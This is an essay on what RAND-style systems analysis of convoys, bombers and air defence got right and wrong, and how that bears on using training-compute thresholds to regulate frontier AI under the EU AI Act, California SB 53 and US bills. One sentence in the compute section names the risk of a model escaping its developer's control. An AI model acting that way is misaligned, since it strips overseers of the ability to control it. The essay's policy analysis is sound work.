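# What quantitative systems analysis got right and wrong about nuclear weapons, and what AI policy can learn from it

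## What systems analysis is and how it came to advise governments

Systems analysis compares whole alternative ways of reaching a goal by their costs and effects, usually with a mathematical model, to advise someone who has to decide. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, developed it after 1946 for questions about bombers, missiles and missile defence. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense made it part of its budgeting, and RAND later applied it to housing, health and policing. Governments now have to make expensive, hard-to-reverse choices about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the advice they receive takes the same form.

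### The five parts

The economist Charles Hitch worked at RAND before he took the method to the Pentagon. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, listed the elements that such a study contains:

- an objective, which is what the decision-maker wants to accomplish;
- alternatives, the different "systems" that might accomplish it;
- the costs, or resources, that each alternative requires;
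- a model, meaning the equations or logical framework that tie together objective, alternatives, costs and environment;
- a criterion, the quantity that relates objectives to costs and by which the analyst ranks the alternatives.

His example, from the Second World War, was choosing which formation bombers should fly when attacking targets deep in Germany. The objective was to destroy the target, the alternatives were the possible formations, and the cost was aircraft lost. The criterion, which was nearly obvious, was to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction.

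The formation problem belongs to operations research, the wartime forerunner of systems analysis, in which scientists used data from current operations to improve the use of existing equipment. Hitch saw no sharp line between the two and thought both had the same five parts. The main difference was how far ahead the analyst had to look. The wartime analyst knew which bomber the crews would fly, how many there were, what bombs they carried and what defences they faced, while an analyst planning an air force ten years ahead knows none of this. Hitch calculated that if ten things can vary and each can take only two values, there are 1,024 cases to compare, and with four values each there are more than a million. The formation problem, simplified to the same degree, had at most sixteen.

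Even with faster computers, somebody still has to find data for every case. The analyst therefore keeps a few variables, chosen mostly by judgement, and leaves out the rest. Hitch wrote of this step, "Probably most systems analyses that go wrong, go wrong here."

### What the convoy analysts had

The best-known piece of operations research, on the size of convoys, shows how much easier the earlier work was. In the autumn of 1942 German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic at a crippling rate. The ships crossed in convoys, groups surrounded by escort warships. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered about forty ships the best size and allowed no more than sixty.

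Patrick Blackett, a physicist, directed the Admiralty's operational research during the Second World War. His group reviewed two years of convoy records. According to a history on the website Weapons and Warfare, which quotes Blackett's account, convoys of fewer than forty ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships, while convoys of more than forty, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the number of ships lost hardly depended on the size of the convoy.

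The group then looked for a reason, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat men. A U-boat was about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. Once inside the escort screen, it sank about the same number of ships in either, because there were always more than enough targets. Its chance of getting inside depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter, which was higher for large convoys. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) explains why with geometry. If four convoys merge into one, the new convoy has four times the ships, area and escorts but only twice the perimeter, so each mile of perimeter has twice as many escorts.

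American data supported the same conclusion. In *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) examined 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 merchant ships lost an average of 0.9 ships, and convoys of 50 to 69 lost 1.0, so a ship in the largest convoys was about a third as likely to be lost as one in the smallest. They cautioned that losses in the North Atlantic had been too low for the statistics to be conclusive.

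After some weeks of argument, the Admiralty changed its orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing. McCue writes in a review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War* that losses in convoy fell dramatically. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from convoy size, because more escorts, better radar and longer-range aircraft arrived at around the same time.

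The finding also depended on U-boat captains continuing to attack in the same way, which data on past losses could not establish. Two Royal Navy studies considered what would happen if, instead of trying to slip through the escort screen, the captains fired salvoes of long-range torpedoes from outside it at the whole mass of ships. Lloyd and colleagues simulated such attacks and concluded that they would have invalidated the standard argument for large convoys. Blackett's advice was good, but he was also somewhat lucky that the German navy did not adopt this tactic.

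The criterion was also less obvious than it looked, because the voyages were meant to deliver cargo and ships in convoy spend time waiting for one another. From a sample of American coastal shipping, Sternhell and Thorndike estimated that convoyed ships carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried alone. They assumed monthly losses at sea of 4 per cent in convoy and 20 per cent outside it. On those figures, convoys would deliver more cargo in total only if the war lasted longer than six or seven months.

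### Why nuclear war was different

Blackett had two years of records, and he could expect to learn within months whether the new orders worked. Analysts of nuclear war had neither advantage, because the two atomic bombs of 1945 fell on a country that had none, and no two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear attacks. Engineers could measure parts of the problem, such as the range of a bomber or the yield of a test explosion, but analysts had to assume how the parts would behave together in a war between frightened governments.

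Studies also rested on many uncertain assumptions. Hitch distinguished uncertainty about performance figures such as bombing accuracy, about the enemy's reactions, about technology (for some years nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work), and about whether to expect a large war, a small one or none. He thought chance variation, the kind of uncertainty statisticians handle best, was the least of the analyst's worries. If a study rests on ten independent best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 per cent, so an analyst who works only with the best guesses ignores nearly all the possible outcomes.

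Feedback was also poor. A new bomber or missile took years to build, and its main purpose was to deter a war. If no war came, the force might have deterred it, a much smaller force might have been enough, or the other side might never have intended to attack. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman described the general problem in a passage quoted in *The Air Force and Operations Research* (Perry, 1969). He said that the less an analysis rests on experience, the less precise its conclusions are, however sophisticated the mathematics.

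### From Project RAND to the Pentagon

RAND grew out of General Henry "Hap" Arnold's wish to keep civilian scientists working on air power in peacetime. Arnold had commanded the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. The contract for Project RAND dates from December 1945, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes what followed. By March 1946 the project was running as a separate division of the Douglas Aircraft Company, and in less than two years it had more than two hundred professionals, including mathematicians, engineers, economists and psychologists. But Douglas hoped to sell aircraft to the same Air Force that its RAND division advised. Its managers came to see the apparent conflict of interest as a threat to sales,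 and RAND's staff disliked working in a firm built around products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation with the help of a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation, though the Air Force remained its main source of money.

John Williams, who headed RAND's mathematics department, argued in 1947 that scientists' wartime successes with small, isolated problems suggested they could treat the whole of warfare the same way. Hounshell calls this goal a "science of warfare". From Edwin Paxson's 1950 study of strategic bombing onward, RAND's researchers repeatedly struggled to decide exactly what they should be maximising, which they called the specification problem.

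Systems analysis reached the top of government in 1961, when Robert McNamara, until then president of the Ford Motor Company, became Secretary of Defense. He made the RAND economist Charles Hitch comptroller, the official in charge of the department's budget. Hitch had just published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* with his RAND colleague Roland McKean, which treated defence as a problem of using scarce resources well. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, also joined the Pentagon and later headed its systems analysis office.

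Their main instrument was the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. Before it, the Army, Navy and Air Force each drew up a budget largely on its own, one year at a time, under headings such as pay, construction and procurement. The Air Force's missiles and the Navy's missile submarines did much the same job, but nobody could compare them by reading the budget. PPBS had three steps. In planning, officials stated what the forces were for and used systems analysis to compare ways of doing it. In programming, they grouped everything that served one purpose into a single "program", whichever service owned it, and projected its forces and costs several years ahead, so that the cost of running a weapon appeared alongside its purchase price. In budgeting, they turned the coming year's share of those programs into a request to Congress. President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies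 to adopt the system in 1965, and it soon had many critics.

Civilians took over these decisions partly because the services had avoided them. Perry argued that all three services preferred not to recommend unpleasant trade-offs, such as giving up bombers to pay for missiles. He thought officials in the Secretary's office stepped in either for that reason or because they no longer trusted the services' judgement.

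Practitioners disagreed about how much the method could deliver. In *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, a RAND handbook for users of such studies, Quade and Boucher (1968) wrote that it gave results "of far greater consequence and reliability" than any alternative. Their colleague Fisher (1966) was more cautious in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, writing that true optimisation was extremely difficult for long-range military decisions and that analysts contributed by sharpening the decision-maker's intuition and judgement.

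### Three tests

These claims call for different evidence. One test is whether the predictions about costs, dates and the size of the enemy's forces came true. Another is whether the recommended option held up, including in circumstances the analysts had not expected. A planner may badly overestimate an enemy's missile force and still choose a weapon that proves sound, or forecast accurately and choose one that fails as soon as the enemy changes tactics. The third test, which is roughly the standard Fisher proposed, is whether the analysis improved the question that decision-makers were asking.

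The convoy study does well on all three, though not perfectly. The pattern in the records recurred in the American figures, and large convoys worked as long as the U-boats kept to their habits. But the question changed during the study. Blackett was assigned to measure how well escorts and aircraft protected convoys, and he came upon the problem of convoy size along the way. McCue quotes his remark that in most of the important cases the researchers found the vital problems themselves. *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, lists a similar idea among RAND's founding principles, that RAND should choose its own subjects as far as possible.

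In hindsight, it is easier to claim that an analysis raised a good question than that it made a good forecast. An analysis should therefore get credit for a question only where there is evidence that officials went on to ask it, and that it was more useful than the one they had asked before.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the AI systems that now worry governments are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends more on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly runs the network on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers do this on thousands of specialised chips at once. "Compute" means processing power, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used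 to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in ninety days.

Many organizations now give advice based on such numbers. Officials use estimates published by government institutes, AI companies, and non-profits such as Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, and METR, which tests what models can do. RAND is also in the field again. SIERC's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (2025) announced a RAND report, produced through a two-year collaboration, on how policymakers might use historical analysis.

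Nuclear history is a popular but disputed source of lessons for AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it, in which the same differences come up repeatedly. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI is also a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment. Software is harder to detect and inspect than uranium, AI progress is unusually fast, and no event has produced a shared view of the danger as Hiroshima did. Chips are the physical input most like fissile material, but they give off no radiation to detect, and controlling them may no longer contain a model once its developer releases the weights.

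Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful because many authors take concepts and warnings from it rather than a template. That seems right, and comparing methods of analysis probably requires less resemblance than copying a treaty or an inspectorate would. But the differences change the analyst's job. RAND's researchers got much of their data from their client, the Air Force, while an analyst who advises a government on AI may depend on data from companies that the advice would restrict. AI's general use also makes both the objective and the costs harder to state. A rule that slows a dangerous application may also slow a medical one, which the analyst has to count as a cost.

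Hatz's list of differences leaves out feedback, which may matter more than anything on the list for judging forecasts. Nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, but a researcher can give an AI model a thousand tasks in an afternoon and count how many it completes. AI analysts are closer to Blackett's position than to Hitch's on questions about what present models can do, although models change so quickly that two-year-old records would be of little use. But like the nuclear analysts, they have no records to show whether a given policy would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

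## Choosing what to maximise: the 1950 bomber study

RAND's first large systems analysis was meant to choose the US Air Force's next nuclear bomber and the bombs it would carry. The work began in 1946 as an engineering study of aircraft that would soon be available. By mid-1947 RAND had recruited Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the American bomber force in England, to lead the main calculations. According to *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, from the start the Air Force wanted useful advice about aircraft, while Paxson and his superiors hoped to show that mathematics could cover every part of an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

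Each part needed more mathematics than anyone had expected. The relations between a bomber's size, shape, weight, engines and performance alone took more than a hundred equations. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade also modelled duels between bombers and fighters using game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each side's best move depends on the other's. The team could compare its model with combat in only a few places, and this was one of them. The model gave a fighter a 60 per cent chance of shooting the bomber down from a certain position, but the figure in the Second World War had been about 2 per cent.

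In June 1949, with no end to the study in sight, RAND's director Frank Collbohm pressed the team for results, and Paxson narrowed the problem to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in the first strike. The team assumed that the Air Force would have a fixed amount of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes an atomic bomb explode) and a fixed sum of money to buy, operate and maintain a bombing force for four years. It compared more than 400,000 combinations and finished its report in March 1950.

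### How the criterion chose the aircraft

Paxson ranked the combinations by damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. He therefore recommended turboprops, in which a gas turbine drives a propeller, over the pure jets that the Air Force wanted. His ideal aircraft had long range, cost little, and performed just well enough to reach Soviet industry once. The Air Force would send large numbers of them, many without bombs, to overwhelm the Soviet defences.

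The first ratio took no account of losses. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, writes that RAND gave the lives of aircrew zero weight because it seemed impossible to quantify them. That is a fair description of the main calculation, but the third ratio did count crews. The best bomber weighed about 107,000 pounds at take-off by the first two ratios and about 170,000 by the third, probably because losing an aircraft means losing one crew whatever its size, so counting crews favours fewer and larger aircraft. Paxson's results therefore showed that the best design depended on which loss he counted.

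Paxson's statement of the problem made the supply of fissile material a fixed limit, although Hounshell writes that the analysis ignored how little of it the United States had. This limit caused trouble when combined with the budget. Once there was an aircraft for every bomb, the only use for the remaining money was to buy more aircraft as decoys, which favoured cheap aircraft.

Assuming a single strike also favoured cheap aircraft. If the war ends after one raid, a bomber that returns is worth no more than one that is lost, so there is little reason to pay for the speed or altitude that would bring it back.

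An invented example shows how these choices can decide the result. A propeller bomber costs $2 million and has a 40 per cent chance of surviving a raid, while a jet costs $5 million and has a 90 per cent chance. Each carries one crew and one bomb, and every survivor destroys one target and flies home. With $100 million, a planner can buy fifty propeller bombers or twenty jets.

| What limits the force | Propeller aircraft | Jets |
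|---|---|---|
| $100 million, one raid, plenty of bombs | 20 targets | 18 targets |
| Twenty bombs, one raid, no decoys | 8 targets | 18 targets |
| Crews (targets destroyed per crew lost) | 0.7 | 9 |
| $100 million, two raids, plenty of bombs | 28 targets | 34 targets |

The aircraft are the same in every row, but the propeller bomber wins only in the first. A shortage of bombs should favour the jet, as it does in the second row, but decoys weaken this advantage. Suppose the defenders can shoot down only twelve aircraft in a raid. Twenty propeller bombers without decoys would deliver eight bombs. If thirty unarmed ones flew with them, the twelve losses would be spread across fifty aircraft instead of twenty, and about fifteen bombs would arrive. The planner would have spent $60 million on the extra aircraft, and put thirty crews in them, solely to draw fire away from the armed bombers.

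### The Air Force's objections

Air Force officers, most of them pilots, hated the study, partly because they wanted a bomber that would go well beyond the performance of existing aircraft. The Air Force had also already settled on an all-jet design for the B-52, its next long-range bomber, in October 1948, and had ordered 87 medium-range B-47 jets a month later. The officers would probably have disliked any study that told them to reverse course.

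But many of their objections were sound and didn't depend on a fondness for fast aircraft. General George Kenney, who ran the Air University, the service's centre for professional education, had his staff write a detailed critique. They argued that the preference for turboprops depended on a small budget, and that jets would be more efficient with a larger one. They also pointed out that Paxson had given no value to bombers that survived the first strike and could fly again, and thought that a study of several strikes would probably favour the jet. Another complaint was that the team had restricted the bombers to North American bases, although the war plans used forward bases for refuelling. Banzhaf notes that this restriction also favoured turboprops.

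The study's assumptions also soon proved wrong. President Truman's proposed budget for the year to June 1950 had limited defence spending to $14.3 billion. After North Korea invaded the South that June, the Defense Department's budget rose to more than $47 billion for the following year and more than $60 billion for the one after. Paxson's team had assumed that the United States would still have only atomic bombs in 1960, but the country tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and had hydrogen bombs in service by 1955. Fissile material did not stay scarce either, and the stockpile grew from 299 bombs at the end of 1950 to more than 12,000 in 1959. The recommendation had depended on a tight budget and a small stockpile, though it would be harsh to blame the team for failing to foresee the Korean War.

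The B-52 entered service in 1955. In 2015 the Air Force still had 76 of the 102 it received in the final production run of 1961 and 1962, and expected to fly them until at least 2040. CSBA takes this as strong vindication of the officers who rejected Paxson's advice. The B-52's long service is good evidence that the jet was the more robust choice, because the bomber went on to carry conventional and precision weapons that nobody had in mind in 1950. It is weaker evidence about the problem Paxson set, since nobody built the turboprop fleet and there was no nuclear war.

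The B-52 did not come from a better optimisation either. *The development of the B-52 and jet propulsion* (Mandeles, 1998) describes a programme in which people disagreed about the requirements, kept revising them, and ended up with a different aircraft from the one they had expected. This disorder helped by keeping the Air Force from committing too early to one design and letting engineers use what they learned along the way.

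The Air Force rejected the method's first big result but kept using the method. It was competing with the Navy for money and the atomic attack mission, and many of its officers saw that it would help to have an argument that looked scientifically rigorous.

### The specification problem

The failure set off a long argument inside RAND about the specification problem, or what to maximise. Some researchers also doubted whether anyone could find an optimum at all in something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. The economists called their version the criterion problem, and it interested them because their profession involved weighing unlike things against each other.

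Jack Hirshleifer, one of the economists, criticised the study within months. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part II* (Banzhaf 2020) summarises two of his complaints. He thought a fixed supply of fissile material made sense for a war next year but not for long-range planning, because a government with enough time and money can make more. He also thought that combining the fixed supply with a large budget had produced the fleet of decoys. This is compatible with the Air University's complaint that the budget was too small, since a budget can be tight for an air force and still large relative to the few bombs it has to deliver.

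Hirshleifer also objected that a bombing study has no price for damage to the enemy or for the loss of a crew, whereas a firm can maximise profit because its sales and costs are both in dollars. He wrote that training a replacement might cost $10,000, but the country might willingly lose $15,000 of equipment to save the man. He argued that there must be some limit to what the country would sacrifice, and that planners should use that limit as the value of a life, "cold-blooded as it may sound".

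In January 1951 six RAND economists, including Hirshleifer, Hitch and Armen Alchian, objected more generally to ratios like Paxson's in *What Is the Best System?* They argued that getting the most physical output from one physical input usually wastes others. Doubling one input while holding the rest constant seldom doubles the output, and the other inputs are scarce too. For example, an air force that minimised the weight of aircraft lost could easily waste money or crews.

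Ratios also hide scale. Roland McKean later illustrated this by comparing a system already on hand that would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion with another that would destroy 200 for $50 billion. The first destroys ten targets per billion dollars and the second four, but a country that chose the first might, in McKean's words, "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". Fixing either the budget or the required damage before comparing systems avoids this problem. McKean's point applies more directly to Paxson's ratios of damage to losses than to his main ratio, for which he had fixed the budget.

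For the time being, the economists' answer was suboptimisation. The analyst takes a smaller part of the problem, treats some variables as given, and finds the best values for the others. The result is not the best solution to the whole problem, but it can avoid comparisons that nobody knows how to make. Suppose the cheapest way to destroy a certain set of targets costs $800 million and loses 1,000 airmen, and another way costs $900 million and loses 600. The analyst rejects any system that costs more and loses more airmen than one of these, and officials choose from what remains, which economists call the efficient frontier.

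Their choice still implies a price per life, since officials who pick the second system pay $100 million to save 400 men, or $250,000 each. The six economists thought analysts should try to learn this price early and design systems around it, although they doubted this was possible for bomber crews. In their 1960 book, Hitch and McKean were more reluctant to set a price, because they thought no existing method gave a generally valid value for a human life. They preferred to show officials the trade-off.

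Suboptimisation still requires a criterion for the smaller problem, and that criterion may conflict with the larger aim. The convoy analysts had faced this difficulty when they compared ships saved with cargo delivered. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that researchers usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". This mistake is easy to make when a convenient number is available, as training compute is for governments deciding which AI models to regulate.

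Alchian came to doubt that better criteria would be enough. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that such analyses of aircraft "will do more harm than good" unless the environment in which people used them changed. Passages from Alchian's work at RAND, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* (2018), suggest what was wrong with that environment. He distinguished an analysis, which works out what follows from a set of assumptions, from a decision, which someone has to make without knowing whether the assumptions are true. Maximising belongs to the analysis, while a decision-maker should think more like a buyer of insurance and pay for several different weapons, some of which will turn out to be unnecessary. An organisation that simply buys whichever weapon wins the analysis will probably buy too little variety.

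This criticism is deeper than Hirshleifer's, because it would apply even if Paxson had priced everything correctly. But it is less helpful in practice, since Alchian accepted that nobody could calculate the right amount of variety in a particular case. He also held that flexibility in a single weapon was no substitute for variety, which the B-52 gives some reason to doubt.

### The Air Defense Study

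RAND first responded to the Air Force's anger by becoming more modest. Quade quickly produced a follow-up study that dealt only with the type of bomber, used the Air Force's own attack plan and allowed for several strikes. Meanwhile, Edward Barlow was planning a second broad analysis, on defending the United States against Soviet bombers. His proposal shrank from 100 pages full of mathematics to 16 pages, and the number of planned component studies fell from 54 to seven. Barlow now warned openly that analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot yet quantify. In March 1951, months before the final report, RAND (1951) set out the main assumptions and invited the Air Force to criticise them.

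RAND's *Air Defense Study* (1951) appeared that October. Barlow's team compared interceptors, missiles, guns and radars for the years 1953 to 1960, looking for the best defence a given budget could buy. They estimated how many attacking bombers each combination would destroy and how much damage the rest would do. They left out passive defences such as shelters, and cautioned that such calculations could not accurately predict how future weapons would perform in unknown situations.

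The cost estimates were wrong almost from the start. A note issued with the report explained that the team had relied mostly on data from 1949 and 1950, much of it manufacturers' estimates from bids, which usually proved too low. Aircraft and missiles had also become more complex than the team had assumed. The note suggested that readers keep each level of defence the same but raise its price. That is sensible if all costs rise together, but the ranking could change if, for example, missiles rose in price faster than interceptors.

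Hounshell counts the study as another failure because it did not produce a workable general method for planning air warfare, but it was more successful as advice. The team saw that Soviet bombers might well attack at very low altitude, where the planned radar network and weapons were inadequate. It made this gap a central theme and recommended a new class of small radars to cover it. According to the report's foreword, work had already begun in some of the directions the team had indicated. Officials could act on the low-altitude finding without trusting the estimates of how many bombers each dollar would stop.

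A much shorter RAND report on air defence, from 1948, did not optimise anything. It expressed doubt that any defence could fully stop a surprise atomic attack, since one bomber could destroy a city. It suggested that spending money on a first-class intelligence service would protect the country better than spending the same amount on any defence system conceivable at the time.

After the Air Defense Study, RAND decided to stop attempting broad analyses in this field and to concentrate on "key component problems" with large potential benefits. By 1952 its managers had given up the goal of creating a mathematical science of warfare. RAND's researchers turned to more limited questions, such as whether missiles or bombers should deliver nuclear weapons, and where the Air Force should base the bombers it was already going to have.

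## Training compute as a measure of AI risk

A government that wants to regulate only the most dangerous AI models has to identify them. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will, for example, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore relied on a measurable proxy for the risk, mostly training compute.

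### Why regulators count operations

There were good practical reasons for choosing training compute. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records. Because it has to reserve the chips, it also knows roughly what the figure will be, so a government can require a risk assessment before the model exists. Large training runs are also expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues for rules based on compute, points out that only a few companies can do the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rules would burden few firms.

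The ease of measuring training compute matters only because compute is related to capability. Models trained with more compute have generally done better on a wide range of tasks. The link between capability and danger is looser, because a very capable model may have strong safeguards and a weaker one may have none. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from risk than capability is.

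For the kind of network behind chatbots, a simple formula gives the approximate total. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the network takes about two operations for each weight (also called a parameter), a multiplication and an addition. During training, working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. So:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

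Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above 10²⁵ and about a third of 10²⁶, the two thresholds that appear most often in law. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count toward training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them for each token would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. This is well below both thresholds, even though the model is larger than the other one.

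### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

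In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later legislation kept the 10²⁶ threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models above it. Developers of such models must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law defines these risks, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill use similar definitions.

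Congress had three major AI bills before it in early December 2026. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and spending. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The comparison gives no compute figure for either of these two bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also gives no figure and refers only to "frontier" models.

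| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Other tests | Who can move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological models | None | Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can designate other models | Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Commerce Department, upwards only |

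In October 2026 there was still no agreement on where to set the compute threshold. A draft bill written by the AI company Anthropic treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

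The number of models above each compute threshold is hard to determine. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. At that rate, the number would double about every eleven months. The projection supports Sacks's general worry, but his company-by-company claim goes much further.

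Even the present count is partly guesswork, because developers often publish too little for outsiders to apply the formula. To find models above 10²⁵, Epoch AI looked for models whose test scores matched those of models already known to be above that threshold, and then estimated their compute. This is a sensible way to build a database, but because it infers compute from capability, the resulting list is poor evidence for the law's assumption that compute indicates capability. The method would also tend to miss models that used a lot of compute but performed poorly. A regulator who can demand developers' records does not need to infer compute from test scores.

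### How compute and capability come apart

Researchers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. The size of the problem depends on how fast the required compute falls. That rate is harder to determine than a count of operations because it varies with the task used to measure capability.

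Suppose a dangerous ability required 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2023. If the requirement halves every year, it will be 1.25 × 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, just above the European threshold. If it halves every eight months, it will be about 4.4 × 10²⁴, and a model with that ability could fall below both thresholds. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a modest difference in the pace of progress can determine whether a fixed threshold still works after three years.

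Developers can reduce compute further through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. A student with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the compute used for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning, but does not mention the compute used for a separate teacher. Testing is needed to determine whether the student is as dangerous as the teacher, since it may copy some abilities much better than others.

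Pistillo and Villalobos list several other routes, which *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an already trained model, or let a model use more compute when answering.

Reinforcement learning can also make training compute a less reliable measure of risk. The model attempts problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The FRONTIER Act counts this compute, but an operation used to practise programming may improve programming far more than one used to read general text, so two models with equal totals can have quite different abilities. A developer can also continue this training for months after the original run. The total may then cross the threshold late, and regulators lose some of the advance notice that made compute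 an attractive measure.

The last source of drift is inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. Either can make it more capable without changing its weights. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing threshold depends on training compute and that none imposes any duty related to inference.

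Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so a model has used as much compute for inference as for training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that is 45 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

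Some of this growth doesn't matter for the thresholds, because extra inference also improves models that are already above them, and regulators will examine those models anyway. The thresholds don't cover a model that looked harmless at the end of training but becomes dangerous when someone with enough chips runs it for longer, or runs ten thousand copies. If the owner of the chips isn't the developer, the owner may have no duties under these laws.

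### Is a rough filter good enough?

Few defenders of thresholds think compute measures risk well. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat it as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise holds that capability tests and risk estimates, rather than compute, should directly decide high-stakes questions, such as whether a developer may release a model. *Beyond Training* raises concerns about inference but still considers training compute a useful pre-screen.

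The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more critical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her describing the link between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is strongest against a threshold that lawmakers write into statute and don't update. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 came close to this. It set the threshold at 10²⁶, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that any new definition would have needed a joint resolution of Congress.

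Calling the threshold a filter answers only half of Hooker's objection. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, but that evaluation corrects the mistake. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, no evaluation follows and nothing later in the process corrects the mistake. The defence therefore works well against Sacks's complaint that a low threshold catches too many models, at least while the duties are light, but much less well against the complaint that capable models fall below the threshold. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the European threshold, though officials first have to learn that such a model exists.

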